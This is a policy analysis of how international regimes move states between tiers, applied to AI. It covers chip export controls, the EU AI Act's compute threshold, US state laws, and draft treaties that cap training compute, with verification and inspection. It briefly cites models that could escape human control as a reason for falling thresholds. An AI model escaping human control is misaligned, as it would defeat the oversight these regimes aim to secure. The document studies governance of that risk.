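| EU trade preferences | Three years in a higher income class | European Commission, unless legislators object | Yearly | No | At least 5, with Indonesia in 2027 | 3.5 for Indonesia | One year in a lower class |
| Aid list | Three years as high-income | Donor governments | Every 3 years | No | 62 | 4.5 expected for Guyana and Panama | One year below the line |
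| UN dues | Share of world income, with adjustments | General Assembly, by formula | Every 3 years | No | Any state whose share rises | Next scale, using older data | Same formula |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A nuclear explosion before 1967 | The treaty text | None for the tiers | An amendment needs all five nuclear-weapon states | None | Impossible | Not applicable |

The six at the WTO include Chinese Taipei, the organisation's name for Taiwan. *Trade and Development in the WTO* (Global Solutions Initiative, 2022) lists it with Brazil and South Korea.

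### Criteria and vetoes

Reformers often ask for objective criteria, and the EU's income rule is the best evidence that they work. The UN's list of least developed countries is the strongest counterexample. Its criteria are just as public and more detailed, yet Bangladesh stayed on the list even after passing all three by wide margins.

Laos had the same exit date as Bangladesh and Nepal but did not ask for more time. Bangladesh's interim government held to the 2026 date and the elected government that followed applied to postpone it, although the country's scores hardly changed between the two. According to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029*, the new government wrote that crises had "severely disrupted" its preparations. The United Nations' *GA resolution on postponement of Solomon Islands graduation from the LDC category* used the same phrase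 about Solomon Islands in 2023 and granted the country three more years "on an exceptional basis".

The request then met no resistance. Bangladesh's ambassador introduced the draft decision in the Economic and Social Council, which adopted it by consensus, according to The Financial Express' *ECOSOC refers Bangladesh’s LDC extension to UNGA*. In the Assembly, Uruguay presented the resolution for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, and France, Canada and the EU spoke in favour. No government had much to gain by objecting. Importing countries would have collected some tariffs but paid more for clothes, and other LDCs may want extensions of their own. Bangladesh stayed on the list because it asked a political body that could move the date and whose members would lose little by agreeing.

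A rule may work better when the country concerned has no veto. The best evidence is the American decision to remove Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan from its preference scheme. The president removed South Korea without needing its agreement, although its income was still well below the level at which removal became compulsory, so the case separates this explanation from the one about criteria. Removing a country's veto achieves little if friendly governments can still delay the decision, and for this reason Nauru fits the explanation worst. It has no vote on the aid list and has passed the income test, but donor governments have twice postponed its exit.

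### What a state loses, and who would gain

States are likely to resist moving tiers less when they have little to lose. Malta and Cyprus fit this best, since EU law already imposed stricter ozone controls on them than the tier they were leaving. Nepal fits worst, since it asked for three more years on the LDC list even though leaving would cost it exports worth roughly 0.2 per cent of GDP.

Phasing out the benefits did not stop Bangladesh from asking to postpone its exit from least developed country (LDC) status, because a country that postpones still gets the whole phase-out later. The LDCs as a group asked in 2020 for twelve more years of market access after graduation, according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh to enjoy duty benefit until 2029 as WTO members allow extension*.

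The renunciations at the WTO show that states can give up benefits even when no criterion requires it. American pressure helped, but India refused despite it. *Developing country status at the WTO*, which compares the three large emerging economies, found that Brazil largely accommodated the demands, India fiercely resisted them and China did some of both. India had more to protect, with about 44 per cent of its workers in farming.

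Pressure also worked where China had little to lose by giving up a benefit. Ukpe and Weinhardt (2023), in *Reforming Special and Differential Treatment for Developing Countries in the WTO*, describe how China gave in to American pressure in 2022 and opted out of the flexibilities in a decision on patents for COVID-19 vaccines. At the time they wrote, China was still claiming flexibilities for subsidies that encourage overfishing, and it is one of the five largest providers of those subsidies. When China gave up new benefits altogether in 2025, the United States replied that there was "hardly anything left to lose", according to Monicken (2025), in *U.S. criticizes China’s forgoing of developing country benefits*. The United States meant this as criticism, but it is also a fair explanation of why China could make the pledge.

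An outside payer may also push for graduation. India's exit from IDA is the best example, because it let donors spend India's large share on poorer countries. Climate finance is the worst example, because the Annex II states would like others to share the cost, but no state has joined them since 1992. IDA donors help decide who leaves, whereas Annex II states cannot add a country that refuses. Payers also don't always want to save the money. Australia is Nauru's largest donor, yet it was among those that proposed the latest delay to Nauru's graduation.

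### Review dates and what happens if nobody acts

Regular reviews work best for UN dues because each scale covers only three years. The General Assembly then has to adopt a new one, and it applies the formula to newer figures. Reviews work least well for the small islands in IDA. Four of them have been partly graduated since the late 1980s, through about a dozen funding rounds. Each round was a chance to move them, but they stayed where they were unless someone acted. Even a review with a fixed date can be delayed, as when donors postponed the 2026 review of the aid list by a year.

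The difference between these two cases suggests that whether a rule moves states also depends on what happens if nobody acts, which the five explanations leave out. Under the EU's income rule, the country loses its preferences unless legislators object. Laos left the LDC list because its exit date arrived. At the WTO and in the climate convention, inaction leaves every state in its current tier, so those who want to move a state have to assemble a majority or a consensus against it. Bangladesh shows that even when exit is the default, it can fail to happen if the process is easy to interrupt.

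### How far the comparison can go

The nine cases in the table are too few to separate five explanations that often occur together. The EU's income rule has public criteria and a yearly review, beneficiaries have no veto, and the EU collects more in tariffs when one leaves, so the rule's success does not show which of these mattered. Comparisons within one regime, such as Laos with Bangladesh, are better evidence because more circumstances are the same.

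Some rules also carry much higher stakes than others. An exporter that loses standard EU preferences may pay a few percentage points more in duty, while a state that gained recognition as a nuclear power could change its neighbours' defence plans. A high count in the table doesn't prove that a rule is good, since 13 of IDA's 46 graduates had to return to IDA.

The most serious problem is that states mostly chose the rules that bind them. Governments are more likely to accept automatic graduation where they expect to lose little, so a strict rule may result from low stakes rather than cause states to move. Trade preferences are a partial exception, because the beneficiaries did not write the rules. But importers could always withdraw those benefits, and a treaty that needs the beneficiaries' signatures could not copy the method directly.

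### Countries, sectors or single provisions

Apart from the EU's product graduation and a few WTO provisions, these rules all move whole countries between tiers. In *The End of Differential Treatment for Developing Countries*, Pauwelyn (2012) compared the trade and climate regimes and argued that treating developing countries as a single group on every issue was neither effective nor equitable. He saw both regimes drawing finer distinctions and expected them to draw more. On this view, negotiators can decide separately whether China needs larger farm subsidies and whether it needs more time to reform its customs service, without settling whether it is a developing country.

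States could graduate by sector or by individual provision. The WTO's test for competitive exports already applies to one product at a time, and its customs agreement lets countries schedule each obligation separately. Ukpe and Weinhardt think the choice should depend on what is being negotiated. Where a country lacks the money or skill to carry out an obligation, everyone gains from its eventual compliance, so criteria for that obligation should cause little controversy. With tariffs and subsidies, one country's easier terms can reduce another's sales, and those who benefit will defend them. In these cases, Ukpe and Weinhardt would combine a measure of the sector's competitiveness with pressure to give up benefits voluntarily, and they do not expect quick results.

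China, India, South Africa and Venezuela defended the country group in their 2019 paper, which Raja (2019) reproduces in *The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries*. They argued from the WTO's founding agreement, which says that customary practices under the GATT should guide the organisation. Countries had long declared their own status under the GATT, so the four concluded that each member alone may decide whether and how to use its special treatment. But a practice that guides the WTO does not stop members from writing a different test into a new agreement, and the 1995 subsidies agreement contains two such tests.

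Their practical argument is better. Many developing countries have few experienced negotiators, and their ministries often fail to coordinate. Such a government is at a disadvantage in every sector, and would be worse off if it had to prove its need in each agreement. The South Centre (2019), a think tank of developing countries, objected to the American draft on similar grounds. If negotiators had to devise easier terms each time, no member could count on getting any.

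The paper's history of exceptions for rich countries supports this worry. In 1955 the United States obtained a supposedly temporary waiver that let it restrict farm imports, and kept it for almost 40 years. It also limited textile imports under a series of special arrangements for more than 43 years. Exceptions negotiated one at a time tend to go to those with bargaining power. Pauwelyn warned that strong states might divide weaker ones or that standards might sink to the lowest common denominator. To prevent this, he proposed objective criteria with at least some multilateral control.

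Splitting the group would also reduce the poorer members' leverage. Ravi counts about 60 developed and emerging economies at the WTO and puts the trade share of the other hundred or so at no more than 10 per cent. Without India, Brazil and China, these poorer members would have little to withhold. Still, the shortage of negotiators affects Laos much more than China, and the large members' interests sometimes differ from those of the small ones.

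Developing countries are already losing priority for special treatment, even though no one has redefined the group. *Differential treatment for developing countries in the WTO* (2021) examined decisions and agreements from 1995 to 2019 and found that developing countries increasingly compete with other disadvantaged groups for special treatment. Ukpe and Weinhardt observe that new agreements increasingly reserve such treatment for LDCs, which is cheaper and less controversial. That probably gives LDCs another reason to resist graduation. *The unmaking of special rights* (Dingwerth, Weinhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift, extending beyond trade, to more fragmented, individualised and informal arrangements.

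The climate regime made only part of this shift. Huggins and Karim (2016) point out in *Shifting Traction* that the Paris Agreement stopped setting different substantive emissions duties for developed and developing countries and relied more on procedure. The country groups remain for finance.

Choosing a threshold for a single agreement or provision is no less political than choosing one for a country's whole status. Ukpe's book proposes criteria for each agreement. In a review of the book, *Review V of Special and Differential Treatment Reform in the WTO*, Weinhardt (2024) cautions against treating statistics as neutral, because any threshold creates winners and losers. The losers would also have to agree to the threshold, and she thinks they may do so only once the stalemate becomes too damaging. A country may be more willing to give up one provision than its whole status, because it would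 lose less. But members would have to negotiate a new threshold for every provision, and each negotiation would give a reluctant state another chance to refuse.

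## Existing AI thresholds and how they are revised

Several governments use thresholds to decide who faces extra AI rules, though none moves a country between tiers because its AI has improved. The United States has ranked countries by how far it trusts them with AI chips. The European Union classifies models, and some American states classify developers.

### The Diffusion Rule's three groups

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls sensitive exports, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. In it, BIS cited the danger that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction (text reproduced in FR Tracker, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The framework, commonly called the Diffusion Rule, sorted the rest of the world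 into three groups. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes how BIS would have treated each group's applications to buy advanced chips.

| Group | Members | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 named allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany | Normally approved |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Poland and Brazil | Normally approved up to a national cap, then normally refused |
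| Bottom | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Normally refused |

A buyer's headquarters counted as well as its location, so a Chinese company could not escape the bottom group by building in Poland.

The cap for each middle-group country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) over 2025–2027. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for AI, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The cap allowed each country roughly 50,000 H100s.

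There were four ways to obtain more:

- **Small orders.** A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and they did not count towards the cap.
- **An agreement between governments.** A country that aligned its policies with Washington's could double its cap, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*.
- **National authorisation.** A company from outside the bottom group could apply for its own allocation in a particular country, worth up to 320,000 chips by the end of 2027.
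- **Universal authorisation.** A company from the United States or the top group could get one approval for data centres in many countries. It could keep no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country.

Chips under either authorisation did not count towards the national cap (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). An American cloud company with a million chips worldwide could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's whole cap. The cap mainly limited countries that wanted to build with companies BIS had not approved.

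Only the agreement between governments depended on a country's own actions, and it raised the country's cap without moving it into the top group. BIS had chosen the 18 allies in that group by name and set no measurable test for joining them. It also declined to set caps for later years, because security needs and the AI industry were changing. Someone would have had to choose new caps by 2028, which at least guaranteed a review.

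The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This limit could rise without a new decision, because BIS exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the largest model whose weights were already public.

### Objections and rescission

The rule left 17 of the EU's 27 members outside the top group, although goods move freely among all 27. Poland protested, and the European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Few of the objecting countries were close to the cap of 50,000 advanced chips, so they probably minded the ranking, and the uncertainty it created for investors, more than the cap.

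The cap also did not vary with population, so it would have allowed India one chip for every 28,000 people and Malta one for every 11.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia had also lobbied hard against it. Poland and India thus left the middle group without meeting any test, because the US government abandoned the groups it had created.

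### What has replaced the country groups

BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule but did not remove it from the regulations until November 2026. In the meantime, officials considered a draft rule that would have sorted purchases by size. Purchases of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have qualified for easier treatment, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, and the largest clusters would have needed a deal between governments. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

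BIS then changed its rules for specific named countries. In July the United Arab Emirates joined a group of close partners that can receive many sensitive goods without a licence. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) attributes this to the country's defence partnership with the United States, its support for an American military operation and its promise to prevent the resale of goods to forbidden buyers (diversion). BIS also approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. Other buyers there still need one, though BIS will normally grant it.

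On 19 November 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil moved the other way, and now need a licence to buy the chips. They had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, and after the rule was rescinded they could generally buy without one. BIS reimposed the requirement, except for buyers with American headquarters, because it thinks too many chips could reach China through these countries. About 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS had announced the change only on 16 November, and Singapore's ministries were still studying the details the next morning, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

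The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains this power but describes no procedure for removing a country. Officials will judge each application partly by how well the country enforces its own export controls, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A government therefore has some idea of what would improve its treatment, but it has no score to reach and no review date.

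The same rule's only numerical trigger applies to data centres. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre can cross this line years after buying its chips by taking on new customers, and would then need permission to serve them. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work across linked sites, because BIS adds up the sites' capacity. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

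The restriction on remote access may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its regulations, and had asked Congress for the authority it now claims to have.

### How a model enters and leaves the EU's upper tier

The EU's AI Act places light duties on all providers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk", who must test their models for serious dangers, reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

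Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) has them. The capability standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

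A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters in a model (its adjustable numbers) by the number of pieces of text it learns from, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text would need 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, although it competed with the leading American models.

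Article 52 sets out how a model changes tier:

1. **Notification.** The provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the test, or of learning that it will.
2. **Rebuttal.** The provider may argue in its notification that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the upper tier.
3. **Designation.** The Commission can put a model in the upper tier itself, including one below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which cover the model's size, training data, compute, abilities and number of users. The annex presumes a large effect on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.
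4. **Reassessment.** Six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider can try again after another six months.

Designation prevents a provider from avoiding obligations just by training a model slightly below the compute threshold. Nvidia used a similar tactic when it designed chips to fall under export limits. But only providers of designated models have the right to ask for reassessment. A model covered because it crossed the compute threshold has no equivalent timetable for removal, however ordinary its abilities have since become.

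The Commission can move such models out of the tier by raising the threshold. Under Article 51(3), it must amend the threshold by delegated act when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, and it can add benchmarks in the same way. A delegated act needs no new legislation, though the European Parliament or the member states can block it within three months, or six if they ask for longer. This is much easier than amending the climate convention's annexes. But the Act sets no date by which the Commission must review the threshold, and the Commission does not appear to have used the power by the end of 2026. Its guidelines of July 2025 kept the threshold at 10^25.

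### American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it becomes a large frontier developer and must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

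Suppose a frontier developer earns $480 million in 2026, $520 million in 2027 and $490 million in 2028. It enters the upper tier in 2028 and leaves it in 2029. The law has no lower exit threshold or waiting period, so a company with revenue near the line could change tiers every year. But a company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer, because the definition has no expiry date.

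California also has the clearest review requirement. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. Under the law, it should prefer tests that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Only the legislature can change the definitions. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing among other things that a test based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

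New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 used a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The governor then negotiated amendments that replaced it with California's compute and revenue thresholds, so New York revised its threshold before the law had applied to anyone. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will report every year on covered developers, but the thresholds are set in the statute. Illinois's SB 315 appears to follow the same model, with a compute test and a revenue test.

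### How fast a fixed number fills up

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, the research institute Epoch AI had counted over 30 such models from 12 developers in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*. Companies announced about two a month during 2024. The count relies on estimates because many developers do not publish their training compute, but an error of a few models would hardly change the trend. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

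The Act defines the tier by comparison with the most advanced models, so covering models that have fallen well behind them is a fault. By mid-2025 the largest training runs used more than ten times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and some of the 30 models above it were already in that position. The EU would be right to cover every model above the threshold, however many there were, if 10^25 FLOP marked the level at which models became dangerous. The number of companies has grown more slowly than the number of models, which limits the burden on the Commission.

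A fixed compute threshold can also miss capable models. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in March 2026. Training compute also excludes much of what now improves a model's answers, such as more time to work on a problem. A threshold can therefore cover a large, outdated model but miss a smaller one that outperforms it.

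The arguments for compute thresholds are mostly practical. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that developers can calculate compute before training starts, that regulators can check the figure against chips and electricity, and that a threshold spares small companies because training at this scale costs tens of millions of dollars. A capability test has to wait until the model exists, and its result depends on how much effort the tester puts in. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination.

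Treating a threshold as a first filter partly answers the complaint that thresholds age, since a filter can catch too many models as long as someone can quickly exempt the harmless ones. It helps less with models below the threshold that may need regulating, because a regulator has to notice them first. The EU has the legal tools for both problems, but each requires a decision by the Commission. California has a fixed date for reviewing its thresholds, but no agency has the power to change them.

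## What automatic graduation would require for AI capability tiers

No AI treaty in force sorts states into tiers by capability. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies only one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention covers AI systems in general and sets no threshold at which a general-purpose model needs special treatment, so the eight jurisdictions in the study that negotiated or signed it took on no duties aimed at such models by doing so.

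In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU asked the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. The United States and China did not sign. They agreed that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel has no trigger, because it is unclear which incidents would warrant using it, according to The Tribune. In November the two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks records the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

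### How draft treaties would change their thresholds

Researchers have written much more specific texts. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods to be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits would be the same for every party, so no state would graduate.

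The draft does let the head of the treaty's technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes the same 30-day power, but its council would have 15 members and decide by majority vote if they could not reach consensus within 24 hours.

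Under both drafts, an emergency change expires if the council does nothing. In the MIRI version, a stricter limit that China disliked would last a month. Scher and colleagues defend the consensus requirement because it also protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That protection is an advantage when the thresholds start low, as theirs do, but requiring consensus makes the treaty slow to respond if training becomes more efficient than the drafters expected. Full review conferences would take place every three years, which they concede may be too long.

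The Executive Council is itself a privileged tier. Its members appoint the head of the technical body, approve inspections and can block changes. Under the draft, other powerful states are expected to join, but there is no criterion for admission, so India or France would have to negotiate for a seat. A government that wanted a seat would have a reason to display its AI capability, much as a state would have a reason to display its nuclear capability under a treaty that admitted new weapon states.

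Other proposals mostly concern where the limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four give no numbers because they concentrate on verification. The other four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a "Compute Pause Button" for stopping large training runs, is one of the stricter proposals, with a limit of 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. Any number in a treaty would therefore be a guess that the parties would have to revise.

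### What makes a state capable

All of these limits apply to training runs or clusters of chips. A tiered treaty would also have to decide which state a model or a chip belongs to and what kind of capability counts.

An automatic graduation rule could count the models trained on a state's territory. That would identify the United States and China but could miss a country whose companies rent computing power abroad. The rule could instead count the chips in the country. The United Arab Emirates might then qualify because of data centres that American companies run there, even if no Emirati company trained a leading model. Or the rule could measure what people in the country can do with models that others have made.

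The choice matters because capability spreads quickly. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If access to a model counted as capability, nearly every state with some suitable computers would reach the present frontier within months. Almost all parties would soon be in the upper tier, so the tiers would no longer distinguish between them.

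Training and computing capacity are therefore better criteria for sorting states, because they show which states can advance the frontier or run advanced models on a large scale. Access still matters for safety, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that once models are catastrophically dangerous to run, a regime would have to monitor even small clusters that could run them. But a treaty can deal with that risk more directly by requiring the developer's home state to have a model tested before anyone publishes its weights, since reclassifying states after they have downloaded the model would be too late.

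A sensible rule would attribute chips to the state where they are, because only that state can let inspectors in. It would attribute a training run to both the state where the chips are and the state where the developer has its headquarters. Otherwise a company could keep its home state in the lower tier by training abroad.

### The cost of delay

If capability doubles every d months, and L months pass between a state meeting the criteria and its new duties taking effect, capability grows in the meantime by a factor of:

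growth = 2^(L/d)

The most common measure this applies to is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon of two hours means a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic both estimated that time horizons double about every four months, although the institute's figure is for an 80 per cent success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several other doubling times, depending on the starting year.

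| Doubling time | Growth in six months | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 4.1-fold | 17-fold | About 5,000-fold |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 512-fold |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 2.6-fold | 6.9-fold | About 330-fold |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |

By comparison, a normal exit from the list of least developed countries takes six years, and a country whose income grows by 3 per cent a year is only 19 per cent richer at the end of that time.

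Even a fast procedure would be slow for AI. Suppose the data are three months old, the next quarterly review is six weeks away, the decision takes two months and the state gets three months' notice. The total delay is nine and a half months, during which the horizon would grow about fivefold if it doubles every four months.

The three-year figures deserve little trust. They vary about 100-fold depending on which of the table's doubling times is used, while the six-month figures vary about twofold. They also describe systems that nobody could test at present, since a 512-fold increase from 16 hours would be more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. Growth could slow if chips, electricity or money ran short. Doubling a system's horizon also does not make it twice as dangerous. The case for speed rests on the six-month and one-year columns, where even the slowest trend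 gives 1.9-fold and 3.6-fold growth.

### Which way a compute threshold should move

A treaty could adjust its compute threshold automatically, as the UN adjusts its income threshold. But the drafters would first have to choose what to hold constant, because the two obvious methods would move the threshold in opposite directions.

Suppose the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. A threshold meant to cover models of a given capability would have to fall by a factor of 27 in three years, to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold meant to cover only the leading models would have to rise by a factor of 125 in the same period, to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.

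| Method | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Constant capability, efficiency up 3-fold a year | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Constant capability, efficiency up 6-fold a year | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Tracking the largest runs, up 5-fold a year | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

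The sixfold row uses a later Epoch AI estimate with a very wide range of uncertainty. After three years, using sixfold instead of threefold changes the threshold by a factor of eight. A treaty shouldn't fix either rate in its text. The technical body could measure efficiency every six months and recalculate the threshold by a published method, with a limit on how far one recalculation could move it.

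Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on why the upper tier exists. If it exists because models above a certain ability could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, the threshold should fall, since the danger doesn't shrink when better models appear. If the purpose is to put the heaviest burden on the leaders, the threshold should rise. Mixing the two purposes causes trouble, as in the EU's AI Act, which compares models with the most advanced ones but uses a fixed number.

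A falling threshold is right for a treaty about danger, but it becomes harder to enforce every year. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 100 chips could reach 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in about six weeks. Those 100 chips would cost around $3 million at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues use, which dozens of governments and many universities could afford. A regime could delay the problem by restricting research into more efficient training, as the MIRI draft does. Otherwise the upper tier would gradually fill as the capability it was meant to identify spread.

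### Why test scores make fragile triggers

Tests of a model's capabilities come only after training, and they have several other weaknesses, all of which appeared in 2026. Still, testing models would seem simpler than estimating computation, and MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly.

Capability evaluations run out of difficult tasks. METR said in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Those measurements could not have established whether any model had crossed a treaty threshold of 40 hours.

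The scoring method can affect a capability estimate more than the choice of model does. METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the results. That difference is at least 24-fold, or about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. A government facing reclassification would insist on the lower figure against rivals insisting on the higher one.

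A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that presents the task and manages what the model remembers. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out unfamiliar environments without instructions. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. If the threshold had been 80 per cent, the choice of harness would have determined whether the model crossed it. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score may better indicate what a determined user could do with the model.

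Finally, tests become obsolete. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best model scored about 5 per cent in July 2025. Epoch AI, which maintains it, declared it saturated about 14 months later, after Astra scored 97.6 per cent. In between, Epoch published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. A treaty that named this test in 2025 would have needed a new test before its first three-yearly review.

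Test results are still useful as one indicator among several, particularly for finding capable models that used little computation. The treaty should name the abilities that matter and let the technical body choose the tests. That body should fix the harness and scoring before it tests anything, and run each new test alongside the old one for a while so that the threshold can carry over to the new one.

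### The parts of a workable rule

The rule below puts these points together. Its numbers are illustrative, and real negotiators would need better ones.

A state enters the upper tier when it meets two of three criteria:

- a developer based there, or working there, plans or carries out a training run above the compute threshold, which starts at 10^25 FLOP and follows the constant-capability method;
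- the state has chips equal to more than 10,000 H100s on its territory, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days on MIRI's assumptions;
- a model trained there passes at least two of three tests chosen by the technical body.

A training run at ten times the compute threshold is enough by itself to graduate a state, just as a high enough income is enough for a country to leave the UN's list of least developed countries. Otherwise, a state must meet two criteria, which protects it from one bad measurement.

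The technical body does the measuring because governments and companies both have reasons to distort their figures. It can start with chips. Scher and colleagues would have each state register its larger clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, which is one reason to set the second criterion at that size. Counting the operations in a training run is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters on the chips and ways of checking a run without seeing its contents. Inspectors would have to visit data centres until those tools are ready.

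Duties begin provisionally a week after a state meets the criteria, and the state can appeal afterwards. The first duties should be easy to undo, such as declaring training runs, admitting inspectors and protecting model weights from theft. An independent panel then has 60 days to rule on an appeal. If no panel is available, the classification stands. The WTO dispute over India's export subsidies shows why this default matters. India appealed the ruling, the appeals body stopped working the following month, and the ruling never took effect.

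A state can leave the tier only if its computing capacity has stayed below 5,000 H100s for a year and nobody there has made a run above the compute threshold for two years. These conditions stop a state from changing tier whenever a data centre opens or closes. The second condition gets harder to meet as the compute threshold falls, because a run that was once below it may later count.

The heavier duties follow in stages. A state might have three months after final classification to pass a licensing law and six months to start paying towards inspections. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests basing the payments on a scale derived from UN dues, so that the parties would not have to negotiate separately over which states are rich.

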